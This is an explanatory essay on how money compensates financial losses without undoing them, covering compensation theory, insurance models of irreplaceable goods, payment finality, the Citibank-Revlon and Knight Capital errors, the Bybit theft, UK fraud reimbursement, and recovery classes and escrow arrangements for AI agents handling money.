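# Monetary compensation for financial errors, and the AI harms it cannot repair

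## What does it mean to compensate a loss, and how does that differ from undoing it?

Compensation is something of value, usually money, that a person receives to make up for a loss. Courts award it to people injured by careless drivers, governments pay it when they take land for a road, and banks and insurers pay it when money goes missing. After a financial error, it often leaves the person who lost money with nothing to complain about. Whether it could do something similar for the worst harms that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause depends on what successful compensation achieves and how that differs from undoing the harm.

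Suppose a company lets a program pay its bills, and the program gets one digit of an account number wrong, sending a supplier's $10,000 to a stranger. The company may spot the mistake in time for its bank to cancel the payment. Otherwise the payment stands, and the stranger or the bank may pay the company $10,000 some days later. If the stranger has spent the money and disappeared, the company's insurer may pay the full $10,000 instead.

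Only the cancelled payment is a reversal, which means undoing the act itself. In the other two endings, the act stands and someone compensates the company by giving it something to restore its position. The company has $10,000 available for the supplier in all three cases, but the results for others differ. When the insurer pays, the stranger is still $10,000 up and the insurer is $10,000 down, so the loss has moved to a firm that agreed in advance to carry it. That result is acceptable to the company and compatible with settlement finality, the rule in payment systems that completed transfers generally stand.

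### Why any $10,000 will do

The company does not care which dollars it gets, because money is fungible, meaning that any dollar can replace the one that went missing. In *Theories of compensation*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2010) distinguishes compensation from restitution, the return of the lost object itself to its owner. The difference is plain for a stolen painting but nearly vanishes for a bank balance, which is a number and contains no particular dollars that the stranger could send back. Goodin allows sentimental exceptions, such as the first dollar somebody ever earned or a banknote from a grandmother who has since died, because the owner values the history of that particular note.

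Someone is made whole if they end up, in their own judgement, no worse off than if the loss had not happened. So if the supplier has charged $150 for late payment in the meantime, a cheque for $10,000 leaves the company $150 short. Goodin takes his standard from the US Supreme Court, which asked for a "full and perfect equivalent" of the thing lost. By that standard, compensation can be too large as well as too small.

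The definition of compensation does not depend on who pays. Page and Heyward (2017), in *Compensating for Climate Change Loss and Damage*, apply Goodin's ideas to people harmed by climate change and describe compensation as centred on the victim rather than the perpetrator. One objection is that nobody can prove whose emissions caused a given storm. Part of their answer is that an international solidarity fund could make the victims whole even if it gave up on making the polluters pay. Similarly, the insurer in the example did not make the typing error, but its money compensates the victim as well as the stranger's would.

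A transfer of resources can repay a harm without righting a wrong, according to an argument by the philosopher Gerald Gaus that Chapman (1991) reports in *Compensatory Justice*, a volume of essays he edited. On Gaus's view, a wrong involves disrespect for another person. If a business partner had stolen the same $10,000, the company might recover every dollar and still have a grievance. A mistyped digit involves no disrespect, which is one reason errors are simpler to compensate than thefts.

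### The same ends or different ones

Goodin tried to explain why a society may not do whatever it likes to people so long as it pays them afterwards. A government may close an unsanitary restaurant without paying the owner, but it may take a field for a road only if it pays. It may not do some other things to people even if it pays. Goodin distinguishes two kinds of compensation to explain these last cases.

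One kind of compensation replaces means. It gives people an equivalent way to pursue the ends they already had, as when someone who has lost a leg receives an artificial one and can go on walking to work. The other kind displaces ends by offering satisfaction from something else. Goodin's example is an all-expenses-paid Mediterranean cruise for someone who has been bereaved. The cruise might in principle leave a widow as contented as before, but her contentment would come from things other than her marriage. Page and Heyward give less strained examples of the two kinds. A farmer who loses livestock to a storm surge can use an award to buy more animals and carry on farming. A worker whom persistent drought has driven out of a valued occupation may get retraining, which helps him lead a different life.

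Standard welfare economics gives little weight to the distinction. If a person is indifferent between two bundles of goods, either will do, and whoever has to pay should pick the cheaper. Goodin answers with the case of a man who finds that someone has sold his house without asking him, for an excellent price that he would have accepted. He still has a complaint, because he never did accept it. Pushing people from one set of aims to another, however good the second set, disrupts their plans and overrides their choices. This won't persuade an economist who thinks that only the level of satisfaction counts. But the argument applies where somebody else imposes the trade, as always happens in accidents and injuries, so it allows for painters who willingly sell one-of-a-kind canvases. It also doesn't assume that irreplaceable things have infinite value.

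Goodin also sees a preference for replacing like with like in public policy. Researchers at Oxford in the late 1970s surveyed eighteen kinds of financial support for ill and injured people in Britain. Only four or five paid anything for pain, suffering or lost faculties, and the rest covered lost earnings and extra expenses. This pattern fits Goodin's theory, but it is only weak evidence for it. The pattern could also reflect thrift, since payments for suffering are hard to calculate and could grow very large.

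Lost money is the clearest case of the first kind because money is almost always only a means. The company wanted its $10,000 to pay a supplier, and a different $10,000 will buy the same goods from the same supplier if it arrives in time. The payment itself replaces what was lost, whereas most other losses need a further step. The owner of a wrecked car, for example, can use the insurance money to buy another. Goodin points out that the existence of a market in such cars helps the owner more than the fair price it sets.

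Irreplaceable goods have no equivalent that the owner could and would buy after losing them. Goodin holds that only ends-displacing compensation is available for these goods. Madock (2021), in *The Irreplaceability of Place*, thinks even that is too hopeful when whole island homelands are lost to the sea. He argues that no bundle of other goods would restore the islanders to their previous position. An offer of money might even add to the injury by treating the homeland as worth its market price. Page and Heyward come close to agreeing when they discuss ancestral burial sites, for which they suggest apologies and memorials alongside payment.

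In *Non-Compensable Harms*, Karhu calls a harm non-compensable if nobody can compensate its victim fully. This includes a killing, where the victim cannot be compensated at all, and a wrongful conviction that has kept a man in prison for most of his life, where the state can compensate him only partly. Compensation therefore comes in degrees, and the fact that a victim was paid is no evidence that the payment was sufficient.

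### Restoring and compensating in recent work on AI

Writers on AI harm do not always distinguish compensating a loss from undoing it. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) sorts more than 66 types of harm into eleven categories and ranks the categories by irreversibility. Environmental harm comes first because extinct species do not return. Economic and corporate harm comes tenth, and financial or occupational harm comes last because restitution, re-employment, insurance or welfare can mostly reverse it.

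Khan and Prithula's ranking looks right for money, but their reason for it confuses compensation with reversal. They use "reversible" both for a loss covered by insurance and for lost data restored from a backup. Restoring the data is reversal in the strict sense, but an insurer's cheque only compensates the company, because its payment to the stranger still stands. They also write that irreversibility makes a harm more serious by removing the possibility of repair or compensation. The insured company is a counterexample, since it cannot get its payment back from the stranger but is compensated in full. Their ranks are judgements rather than measurements, and the column of notes seems not to have been re-sorted with the rest of the table, since the note next to economic harm is about a mistaken arrest. The low rank of financial harm is plausible on other grounds, but the table adds little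 evidence for it.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026) define these terms more carefully in *Can You Undo It?*. They study AI agents, programs that use software tools to edit files, change databases or send messages, and ask what it would take to recover from each action. In their scheme, exact restoration requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that whoever is acting has the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Compensation requires only a further step that reaches a state the user accepts as equivalent, at a cost with a known limit. The right-hand column below applies their five classes to the misdirected payment.

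| Class | Test | The $10,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes | The program only looks up the account |
| R1, restorable | The three requirements hold | The payment is still in a queue, and the program can cancel it |
| R2, compensable | A known step reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded cost | The payment has gone, but a refund procedure returns the sum for a fixed fee |
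| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | The company must persuade the stranger, or sue |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls or compensates the consequence | The stranger has vanished and nobody else will pay |

An insurance claim would probably fall under R3 because it needs an outside process, even though it fully compensates the company. The classes measure how hard recovery is for whoever acted, not the final position of whoever bore the loss. Waghmare and Sufi also stress that "compensable" does not mean harmless. People can suffer before the compensation arrives, and a nominal refund does not prove that every consequence has been addressed.

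Their data suggest that exact undoing is rarer than it looks. In their registry of 536 software tools, draft labels place 31 in the restorable class (R1), 18 in R2 and 115 in R4. One of the two authors then reviewed 150 of the tools, including all 31 labeled R1, and rated only two of the 150 restorable. He mostly approved ratings that an AI system had proposed, so this is weak evidence about any single tool. Still, part of the disagreement was over whether an outsider might have seen the change and who had the power to undo it, and optimistic labels tend to omit those conditions.

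Undoing an error can also cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, let a second writer change it, and then restored the file from a saved copy. In all eight trials, this erased the second writer's work. A bank would cause similar trouble if it took $10,000 back out of the stranger's account after he had innocently paid his rent with it, whereas an insurer's payment disturbs nothing that has happened since. Reversal is therefore not always the better remedy, and a loss that money can replace often does not need to be reversed.

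The company can be rescued because money from any source can fully compensate whoever bore the loss, even though the act is not undone. We need to test whether the same is true of four catastrophic harms from AI: deaths, the leak of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) or of hazardous knowledge, self-replication (AI systems making and running copies of themselves), and the loss of human control over AI.

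## Why does a sum of money restore some losses in full and others not at all?

A payment of $10,000 makes up for the mistyped transfer whether the company is a corner shop or a multinational. If the owner had lost her eyesight instead, the sum needed might depend on how rich she was, and there might be no sum large enough. In *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, Cook and Graham (1977) modeled how people value and insure irreplaceable things, such as family snapshots, a pet, good health or the life of a spouse. Their model explains why money can fully repair some losses, and it implies that people may not want full compensation for the others.

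### The price of a loss to the person who bears it

In the model, a person has wealth W, which counts everything except the good at risk. If the person keeps the good, their utility (a number for how well off they are) is Ub(W). If they lose it, their utility is Ua(W), which is lower at every level of wealth. More money always helps, but each extra dollar helps less than the last. The utility gained from one more dollar is called marginal utility, written Ua′(W) after the loss and Ub′(W) without it. Economists call such utility state-dependent because it depends on what has happened to the person as well as on their wealth. The simpler assumption that only money matters often fits life, health and disability insurance badly, a complaint that *Risk aversion with two risks for state-dependent utilities* (2026) traces to the 1980s.

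Compensation, C(W), is the smallest payment that would make up for losing the good:

Ua(W + C) = Ub(W)

If no payment is large enough, C is infinite. The ransom, R(W), is the most that the person would pay to keep the good:

Ua(W) = Ub(W − R)

Nobody can pay a ransom larger than their wealth, but compensation has no such limit.

A good is replaceable when its ransom does not change with the owner's wealth. This happens when a market lets the owner buy an equivalent or sell the original at the same price, because that price is enough to compensate the owner, who would not part with the good for less. Cook and Graham give the example of General Motors shares, which have the same price for everyone. In another of their examples, a woman inherits a diamond brooch that she could sell for $200, while an equally good one costs $500. She probably values it at something in between, so if a thief took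 it and she received $500, she would keep the cash. Cook and Graham count the brooch as irreplaceable because she could buy another but would not.

### Three losses in numbers

If the loss is purely L dollars, keeping the good is the same as having L more to spend, so Ub(W) = Ua(W + L). The equation for compensation becomes Ua(W + C) = Ua(W + L), which gives C = L at every level of wealth. The ransom is also L. The mistyped payment is a loss of this kind, so the compensation for it doesn't depend on the company's size.

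Now suppose that the good is a sense of smell, with Ua = ln W and Ub = ln W + ln 2. Since ln W + ln 2 equals ln 2W, being able to smell is as good as having twice the money. It follows that C = W and R = W/2. Some finite sum is always enough, but it grows with wealth. (These functions are a special case of an example in Cook and Graham's appendix.)

Finally, suppose the good is a lifelong friendship, with Ua = −1/W and Ub = 1 − 1/W, and count wealth in units of $100,000. Someone with W = 0.5 has a utility of −1 while the friendship lasts. After losing it, they would need W = 1 to get back to −1, so C = 0.5, or $50,000. Someone with W = 2 has a utility of 0.5 while the friendship lasts. After losing it, their utility would stay below zero no matter how rich they became, so no sum is sufficient.

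| Wealth | C and R for $10,000 | C for smell | R for smell | C for friendship | R for friendship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $16,667 |
| $90,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 | $45,000 | $810,000 | $42,632 |
| $200,000 | $10,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | No sum suffices | $133,333 |

The person with $200,000 would give up two-thirds of it, but not all of it, to keep the friendship. So Goodin's point that irreplaceable things need not have infinite value holds even where compensation is impossible. C is infinite because there is a limit to how much money can improve the life of someone who has lost the good. If their life with the good was better than that limit allows, no payment will make it as good again.

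The functions are invented, and only people's actual preferences can settle which of them resembles a given loss. But in the friendship column, money is sufficient for the poor and not for the better off, and Cook and Graham's footnotes include a similar but grim example from the economist E. J. Mishan. A man whose family is close to starvation might agree to die in return for a sum that would save them, whereas a man without dependents or needy friends would have little reason to accept any sum.

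### Why people would not insure what they cannot replace

An insurance premium is fair when it equals the chance of a payout multiplied by the size of the payout. Someone with $100,000 and a 1% chance of losing $40,000 would pay a fair premium of $400 for full cover, leaving them with $99,600 whether or not the loss occurs. Without cover, they would have either $100,000 or $60,000, which also averages $99,600 given the odds. A risk-averse person, for whom each extra dollar does less good than the last, prefers the certainty. If their utility is logarithmic, they would value going without cover the same as having a certain $99,490, so they would pay up to about $510 for the cover. It is worth more to them than the $400 premium because an extra dollar adds two-thirds more utility at $60,000 than at $100,000.

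Cook and Graham let people move money between the two outcomes at fair odds and ask which division gives the highest expected utility. The answer satisfies

Ua′(Wa) = Ub′(Wb)

where Wa is the person's wealth if they lose the good and Wb is their wealth if they keep it, after the premium and any payout. If an extra dollar would do more good after the loss, they should buy more cover, and they should stop once it would not. For a pure money loss, this means full insurance.

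The condition implies no insurance against losing the sense of smell. The functions ln W and ln W + ln 2 have the same slope, 1/W, so the condition holds only when Wa = Wb. Someone who can no longer smell is worse off at any given wealth, but an extra dollar does her no more good than it did before. If she is a chef and would also lose $40,000 in earnings, she should insure only the $40,000. Both functions for the friendship also have the same slope, 1/W², so the person whom no sum could compensate buys no insurance.

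Suppose that the woman with $100,000 and a 1% risk to her sense of smell insists on full compensation anyway. She pays about $990 for a policy that would pay her about $99,010 if she lost it. That leaves her with $99,010 if she keeps her sense of smell and $198,020 if she loses it, and she is equally well off either way. But the last dollars of the payout do her only half as much good as they would if she kept her sense of smell, which is far more likely. The policy lowers her expected utility by as much as losing $300 would.

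More generally, Cook and Graham prove that people buy less than full compensation whenever their ransom for the good rises with wealth. Some would not insure even the financial part of the loss, and some would bet on keeping the good, for instance by buying an annuity instead of life insurance. If people insured only financial losses, a household would cover each member for their net contribution to its finances plus the cost of a funeral, which would be a negative amount for a dependent child.

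People still care about such losses. The woman who buys no cover would pay about $690 to remove the 1% risk to her sense of smell. The person with $200,000 would pay about $3,900 to remove a 1% risk to the friendship, although no payment afterwards would be enough. (Economists derive the "value of a statistical life" from similar trade-offs between money and small risks of death.) Removing the risk makes the loss less likely, whereas insurance only changes how much money a person has when it happens. Money can therefore be well spent on preventing such losses even when nobody would want it as a payout.

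### The case against paying victims in full

Cook and Graham thought it reasonable to assume that richer people would pay more to keep their lives, their health and their freedom from pain. They concluded that full compensation for deaths and injuries is inefficient because the settlements will be "too high", and added that running a compensation system is costly. Victims hardly suffer from receiving too much, but Avraham (2005) explains in *Should Pain-and-Suffering Damages be Abolished from Tort Law* that manufacturers can pass the cost of damages on to their customers. Everyone who buys a trampoline then also pays for insurance that they may not want.

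The argument is weaker for a bystander who never bought anything from whoever injured her. Avraham extends it to strangers by asking whether potential victims would pay for the same cover themselves. That is a fair test of what the cover is worth, but the award costs the bystander nothing if she doesn't pay a premium.

By the 1990s, legal economists had developed the argument into the insurance theory of tort, the branch of law under which injured people sue for damages. *Harm and Money* (Feldman, 1997) discusses this theory, which holds that courts should award nothing for losses that a rational person would not have insured. The main example is pain and suffering. The theory had political support, and when Feldman wrote, 23 US states had laws limiting damages for pain and suffering.

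Cook and Graham also object that full compensation makes injurers too careful. Suppose a court would award the woman $100,000 for losing her sense of smell. A manufacturer would then spend up to $1,000 to remove a 1% risk of that loss, although she would pay only about $690 to be rid of the same risk. An award of about $69,000 would make the manufacturer exactly careful enough. The insurance theory recommends awarding nothing, because she wants no insurance against the loss, but then damages would give the manufacturer no reason to spend anything. Feldman reports that insurance theorists concede this and want safety statutes, fines or taxes to deter injurers instead. Karapanou and Visscher (2010), in *Quality Adjusted Life Years as a Way Out of the Impasse*, propose calculating damages for pain and suffering from the years of healthy life that an injury takes away. The impasse in their title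 is between awards that deter and awards that insure.

The result also depends on Cook and Graham's stated assumptions that the insured person cannot affect the chance of loss, that everyone can observe it, and that insurance is available at a fair price. They also assume a large group of insurers whose total wealth is the same whether or not the losses occur, which is reasonable for broken arms but not for a disaster that also ruins the insurers.

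### Does illness make money more or less useful?

Later theorists have shown that the best payout depends on how a loss changes the value of money to the owner. *The design of an optimal insurance contract for irreplaceable commodities* (Huang and Tzeng, 2006) treats the sentimental value of a good separately from its owner's wealth. The best policy pays more than the financial loss if losing sentimental value makes an extra dollar more useful to the owner, and less if it makes an extra dollar less useful. In one example, an owner who suffers no financial loss still wants a payout, because each dollar is more useful after the sentimental loss.

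This is compatible with Cook and Graham because the two papers define "full" insurance differently. Huang and Tzeng mean a policy that covers the financial loss, whereas Cook and Graham mean one that leaves the person as well off as before. A policy can pay more than the financial loss and still leave the person worse off. Full compensation for losing her sense of smell would double the woman's wealth, which would halve the benefit she gets from an extra dollar. She would choose that much coverage only if the loss of smell itself doubled the benefit of an extra dollar. If it raised the benefit by less, she would choose a payment larger than her financial loss but smaller than full compensation.

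Economists have tried to measure the effect for illness, but they disagree even on its direction. Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2013), in *What Good Is Wealth Without Health*, found that marginal utility tends to be 10% to 25% lower when a person's count of chronic diseases is one standard deviation higher. With logarithmic utility and fair insurance, people would then plan to have 10% to 25% less to spend when ill, after medical bills.

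Leive and Sun (2025), in *Fit to consume*, found a smaller effect in the same direction. They used 55 monthly waves of a survey of older people in Singapore to track how spending changed as people fell ill. A one-standard-deviation decline in health went with a 10% fall in spending on nondurable goods, with sharp cuts to food, restaurant meals and holidays. People with large medical savings accounts cut back about as much as people with small ones, so a shortage of money for treatment was probably not the cause. Leive and Sun calculate that the marginal utility of consumption is 3.5% higher for each standard deviation of better health.

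In Germany, by contrast, Kanninen, Böckerman and Suoniemi (2026) found in *Income–Well‐Being Gradient in Sickness and Health* that money is more useful to people when they are sick. They compared the life satisfaction of the same workers in healthy years and in years with more than six weeks of sickness absence. They model part of the harm as a "fixed cost of sickness", as if illness had removed a set sum from the person's income, so a payment of the same size would cancel that part. They also allow for a separate drop in satisfaction that does not change how useful money is, like the loss of the sense of smell. This drop has no effect on the sickness benefit they recommend. Their data are annual, so they cannot tell whether someone was ill on the day of the interview.

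Some of the disagreement may come from averaging over very different people and illnesses. Brown, Goda and McGarry (2016), in *Heterogeneity in State-Dependent Utility*, asked people directly and found large differences that standard personal characteristics mostly did not explain. People valued money more in a future with a disability that limited their work than in one with a disability that required long-term care. De Donder, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Income Gradients in Health-State Dependence*, studied how illness changed the ability of 17,931 people aged 65 and over in 15 European countries to make ends meet. They found that illness made an extra euro less useful to people on low incomes and more useful to those on the highest incomes. The income at which the effect changed direction ranged from about €18,000 to €45,000, depending on how they measured illness.

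On average, people in that study needed between 2.1% and 18.1% more income after a health shock to regain the same material standard of living. De Donder and colleagues deliberately leave out the direct misery of being ill, so these figures don't put a price on health. Their result for poorer people also shows that needing more compensation doesn't always mean wanting more insurance. Each euro does less for a poorer person who is ill, so restoring their standard of living takes more euros. For the same reason, someone planning ahead would move money from times of illness to times of health.

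These studies undermine any general rule that courts should award nothing beyond financial loss, since money becomes more useful for some people and some conditions. They provide much weaker support for full compensation. Most of them concern older people with chronic conditions or workers on sick leave, so it would be rash to extend either finding to catastrophic injuries.

### What people choose to insure

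Another way to test the insurance theory is to see whether people want cover for pain and suffering. Avraham ran two experiments in which participants considered buying products that ranged from $40 padding for roller skates to $800 car tyres. Each product could cause injuries, from a migraine to a coma. Participants stated how much extra they would pay for insurance against the financial damage and, separately, against the pain and suffering. In both experiments, 89% bought both kinds of insurance or neither, and on average most paid exactly the same amount for each.

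This is hard to reconcile with the claim that rational people want cover only for financial losses. But the purchases were hypothetical, and participants may have given identical answers because they had a rough price in mind for "insurance" and did not think about how useful money would be to them in a coma. Wanting some cover for pain also does not mean wanting enough to be fully compensated.

Evidence from real insurance markets is no clearer. Opponents of cover for non-financial losses usually point out that parents rarely insure their children's lives. Croley and Hanson (1995), in *The Nonpecuniary Costs of Accidents*, reply that obstacles in the market can hide real demand. Avraham adds that a strong social norm against benefiting from a child's death may deter parents from buying such policies. He also cites Croley and Hanson's figure that 14% of ordinary life policies covered children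 under fifteen, with an average benefit of $22,000. This seems to count against the theory that the right amount of cover is negative, though Avraham acknowledges that some parents may buy early so that the child can get insurance later. The economist Patricia Danzon found that 57% of the US labour force had accident insurance that pays a fixed sum for an injury, whatever the expenses. She took the small sums as a sign of weak demand. Avraham replies that people who already expect compensation from the courts have less reason to buy insurance.

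### Damages as justice

Feldman thinks this dispute is irrelevant, because even if economists knew exactly what cover people would buy, courts should not necessarily award the same amount. Insurance and damages both give money to people who have had accidents, but she argues that different norms should govern them. Courts have long described their aim as making the victim whole. That aim is hard to reconcile with the insurance theory, under which a careless driver could owe his victim nothing for years of pain because she would not have bought insurance against it.

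This account is more persuasive about what injurers owe than about what money achieves. Under Gaus's distinction between harms and wrongs, justice may require a driver to pay a large award even if it leaves his victim far worse off than before the injury. Feldman reports the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin's view that damages can show respect for an injured person even though money cannot make her whole. Feldman herself denies that money is powerless against pain and suffering. She points out that economists often define a loss as "nonpecuniary" and conclude from the definition that money cannot relieve it, which they still need to show.

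That objection is strong against some of the insurance theorists, but weaker against Cook and Graham, who define an irreplaceable good by what its owner would buy and let C be finite or infinite. A finite C is also compatible with much of what Feldman wants, since a large enough award would then relieve the suffering in full. If C is infinite, a court may still have reason under a theory of justice to award money, but no sum would be enough.

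Feldman notes that someone who receives damages for an amputated arm does not get the arm back and may spend the money on anything, so being made "whole" can only be a metaphor. In *Murphy v. Eaton, Yale & Towne* (1971), a judge told the jury that nothing counts as compensation unless it puts the injured person in as good a condition as before. A US federal appeals court held that this instruction was a serious enough error to overturn the verdict, because there might be no amount of money that could restore the person to that condition.

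## How are financial errors repaid when the transaction stands?

Any $10,000 would make the company with the mistyped payment whole. Its bank can't simply take the money back out of the stranger's account, because the designers of payment systems deliberately stop senders from reversing transfers that have settled. Most repayment in finance is therefore a second payment, from the recipient or somebody else.

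### Why transfers are final

*Principles for financial market infrastructures* (2012), issued jointly by a committee of central banks (CPSS) and an association of securities regulators (IOSCO), sets the international standards for payment systems. Under Principle 8, a system should make settlement final by the end of the day a payment is due, or sooner where necessary, and define the point after which a sender can no longer revoke a payment. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012) define final settlement as an "irrevocable and unconditional transfer" of an asset, or the discharge of an obligation under its contract.

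Payments between banks are final because banks spend what they receive. Suppose Bank A sends Bank B $100 million in the morning, Bank B uses most of it to pay Bank C, and Bank A fails in the afternoon. If Bank A's liquidator could cancel the morning's payment, Bank B would lose the $100 million after spending most of it. Bank B might then miss its own payments, and Bank C would have to worry about losing the money it had received from Bank B. Each bank would foresee this, treat incoming money as a loan to the sender, and hesitate to pass it on.

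A right to revoke mistaken payments would cause similar trouble. Bank B cannot tell in the morning which payments will turn out to be mistakes, so it would have to doubt all of them. Finality makes mistakes harder to undo for the few people who mistype an account number so that everyone else can rely on money that has arrived.

But the company can still sue the stranger for an equal sum, because finality determines only whether the transfer stands, not whether the stranger may keep the money.

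### Claiming the money from the recipient

Lawyers call this a claim for restitution. Judge Park's concurrence in *In re Citibank* (2022) sets out the general rule that people who receive money by mistake have to give it back. The recipient repays the money out of the mistaken payment and owes no more than the sum received. If the stranger still has the $10,000, he loses only a windfall by returning it.

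As an exception, the defence of "discharge for value" lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment that settles a genuine debt, if the creditor did nothing to induce the payment and had no notice of the mistake.

Citibank and a group of lenders spent two years in court over this exception. In August 2020, Citibank was handling payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest, according to S&P Global (2021), but it sent them more than $900 million, enough to repay the whole loan. The extra money was Citibank's own, Courthouse News reported. Some lenders agreed to return about $385 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). A group of fund managers acting for the others kept more than $500 million. They argued that they had received exactly what Revlon owed and had no reason to expect such a blunder from a sophisticated bank, Insurance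 Journal (2022) reported.

The trial judge agreed with the fund managers in February 2021. Three Second Circuit judges unanimously overturned his decision in September 2022, in *Citibank v. Brigade*. They held that the defence applies only to a debt that is already due, and Revlon's loan was not due for another three years. They also held that the lenders had ignored warning signs. Revlon was in obvious financial trouble and had not given the notice of early repayment that its contract required. LexBlog explains that a prudent investor would have called Citibank and learned of the mistake at once.

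Citibank and the fund managers were fighting over who would bear the risk that Revlon could not pay. If the fund managers had won, their lenders would have been repaid in full, and Citibank would have had to try to recover its money from Revlon, which filed for bankruptcy in June 2022. The ruling returned that risk to the lenders, who had accepted it when they made the loan.

Citibank could have won in court and still not been repaid. After the trial, the judge unfroze the disputed money. The bank warned that it might have difficulty recovering it even if its appeal succeeded, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Judge Says Revlon Lenders Can Access Citi's Mistaken Loan Payment*. American Banker's *Citigroup's $900 million Revlon blunder ends with a dismissal after bank's victory* reported that the last holdouts agreed to return their share of the $504 million that the creditors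 still had. Citibank recovered the principal, but this took more than two years, even though the bank was pursuing well-known investment firms. It would be much harder to recover $10,000 from a stranger who had spent it and disappeared.

### Firms that pay for their own errors

Restitution could not help Knight Capital, a large US stockbroking firm, because the people on the other side of its mistaken trades had given it shares or money in exchange for what they received.

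*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes how the error happened. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. That server still held an old function that could no longer detect when it had filled an order. On 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the old function, and in about 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, which set off the old function there too.

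Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

The New York Stock Exchange let most of the trades stand. It identified irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. In those six, it cancelled only trades beyond a set price. For the tiny company Wizzard Software, that price was $4.68, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange*. The stock had closed at $3.50 the day before and reached $14.76 during the error. Someone who sold to Knight at $4.60 kept the profit, while the exchange undid any sale at $14. CMS's *SEC Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012) quotes the head of the SEC,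 Mary Schapiro, who thought that clear rules about which trades could be broken had given the market certainty. The argument for finality in payments is much the same.

Knight therefore had to pay out of its own capital. Knight Capital Group (2012) told its shareholders that the loss frightened customers and trading partners and caused a liquidity crisis that threatened the company's survival. Five days after the error, six groups of investors, including Blackstone and the rival trading firm GETCO, invested $400 million. In return they received preferred stock convertible into about 73% of the company, according to Knight Capital Group's *Form 8-K* (2012). A deal of that size would normally need a shareholder vote, but Knight used an exception for companies that might not survive the delay.

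The $400 million saved Knight but compensated nobody. The investors were buying most of the company at a low price. They could convert their stock at $1.50 a share, while Knight's ordinary shares were trading at $3.11 that afternoon, according to Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue*. The holders of the existing 97.8 million shares (Knight Capital Group, *Form 10-Q Quarterly Report*, 2012) went from owning all of Knight to about 27% once the new stock was converted, so they bore most of the loss. Knight also agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, but that was a penalty for poor controls. The SEC found that Knight's orders had also moved prices for other traders, leaving some better off and others worse off.

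In February 2025, thieves took a larger sum from the exchange Bybit, about 400,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether, worth around $1.5 billion. The thieves, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, tricked Bybit's staff into approving a transaction that looked routine but gave away control of a wallet. Nobody could cancel the transfers, because a blockchain, the shared record on which they take place, has no central operator who can reverse a payment. Suing the thieves was also hopeless, although other companies froze a small part of the money.

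Bybit still let customers withdraw what they were owed, and announced that it could cover the loss even if it recovered nothing. Within about three days, it said it had replaced the missing ether through loans, large deposits and purchases. Ether is fungible, so customers did not need the stolen units back. Bybit, and hence its owners, bore the loss. But no public insurance scheme covered the customers, so they could have recovered at most what Bybit owned or could borrow.

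### When a bank or an insurance fund pays

Victims depend less on the wealth of whoever caused their loss if the law sets in advance who else must repay them. The UK has done this for authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money, for example by posing as their builder and giving them a new account number. The transfer is final, and the criminal has often moved the money on before anyone notices.

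Since 7 October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most such victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The scheme covers consumers, very small businesses and small charities. The victim's bank pays first, then collects half of the cost from the firm that received the payment. The criminal keeps any money that is not recovered, and both firms reimburse the victim from their own funds, so the final cost falls on their shareholders and perhaps on their other customers.

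The UK's Payment Systems Regulator reported in 2025 that victims had got back 86% of the money lost in cases covered by the scheme during its first three months. That is a high proportion for losses that mostly could not be reversed, but it excludes losses the scheme does not cover, such as payments sent abroad. Even under the scheme, someone who loses £100,000 will be at least £15,000 out of pocket unless their bank chooses to pay more than it must.

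Guaranteed refunds might make people careless with their money. The rules allow for this by letting a bank deduct up to £100 from a claim and refuse customers who were grossly negligent, unless they were vulnerable. The receiving firm pays half the cost, which gives it a reason to find out who is opening accounts with it. Three months of data is too little to judge how well these incentives work.

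The scheme would not help the company in the example, because nobody deceived it into mistyping the number. Deposit insurance would not help either, because it covers the risk that a bank fails. Once the stranger has repaid the $10,000, the company has a claim on its bank for that amount. If the bank then failed, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in the United States would repay the deposit from a fund that banks build up through regular premiums. The limit is $250,000 for each depositor at each bank, with separate limits for different categories of account.

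| Route | Who pays | From what fund | Up to what limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restitution | The recipient | The mistaken payment, or the recipient's other assets | The sum received |
| Absorbing the loss | The firm that made the error or suffered the theft | Its own capital and whatever it can raise | What the firm can afford |
| UK fraud reimbursement | The victim's bank, which recovers half from the receiving firm | The two firms' own money | £85,000 per claim |
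| US deposit insurance | The FDIC | Premiums from banks | $250,000 per depositor, bank and account category |

### Insuring what an AI agent does with money

An AI agent that trades or pays bills needs access to its user's money before anyone can check the result. In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose deciding, before the agent starts work, who will pay if it fails. Their Agentic Risk Standard, published in April 2026, is a set of rules for holding and releasing money during a job, with its main parts borrowed from finance. A third party holds the user's fee in escrow until the job is done. An underwriter can insure the money the agent handles, and the agent's provider may have to put up collateral, which it forfeits after certain failures.

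In their running example, Andy wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. He and the provider agree on a $2 fee, which goes into escrow. The underwriter offers to insure the $10 for a $0.20 premium if the provider posts $1 as collateral. The agent receives the $10 only after that. An evaluator later checks the bank's receipt against the signed agreement. If the exchange has gone through as agreed, the provider receives its fee and gets its collateral back.

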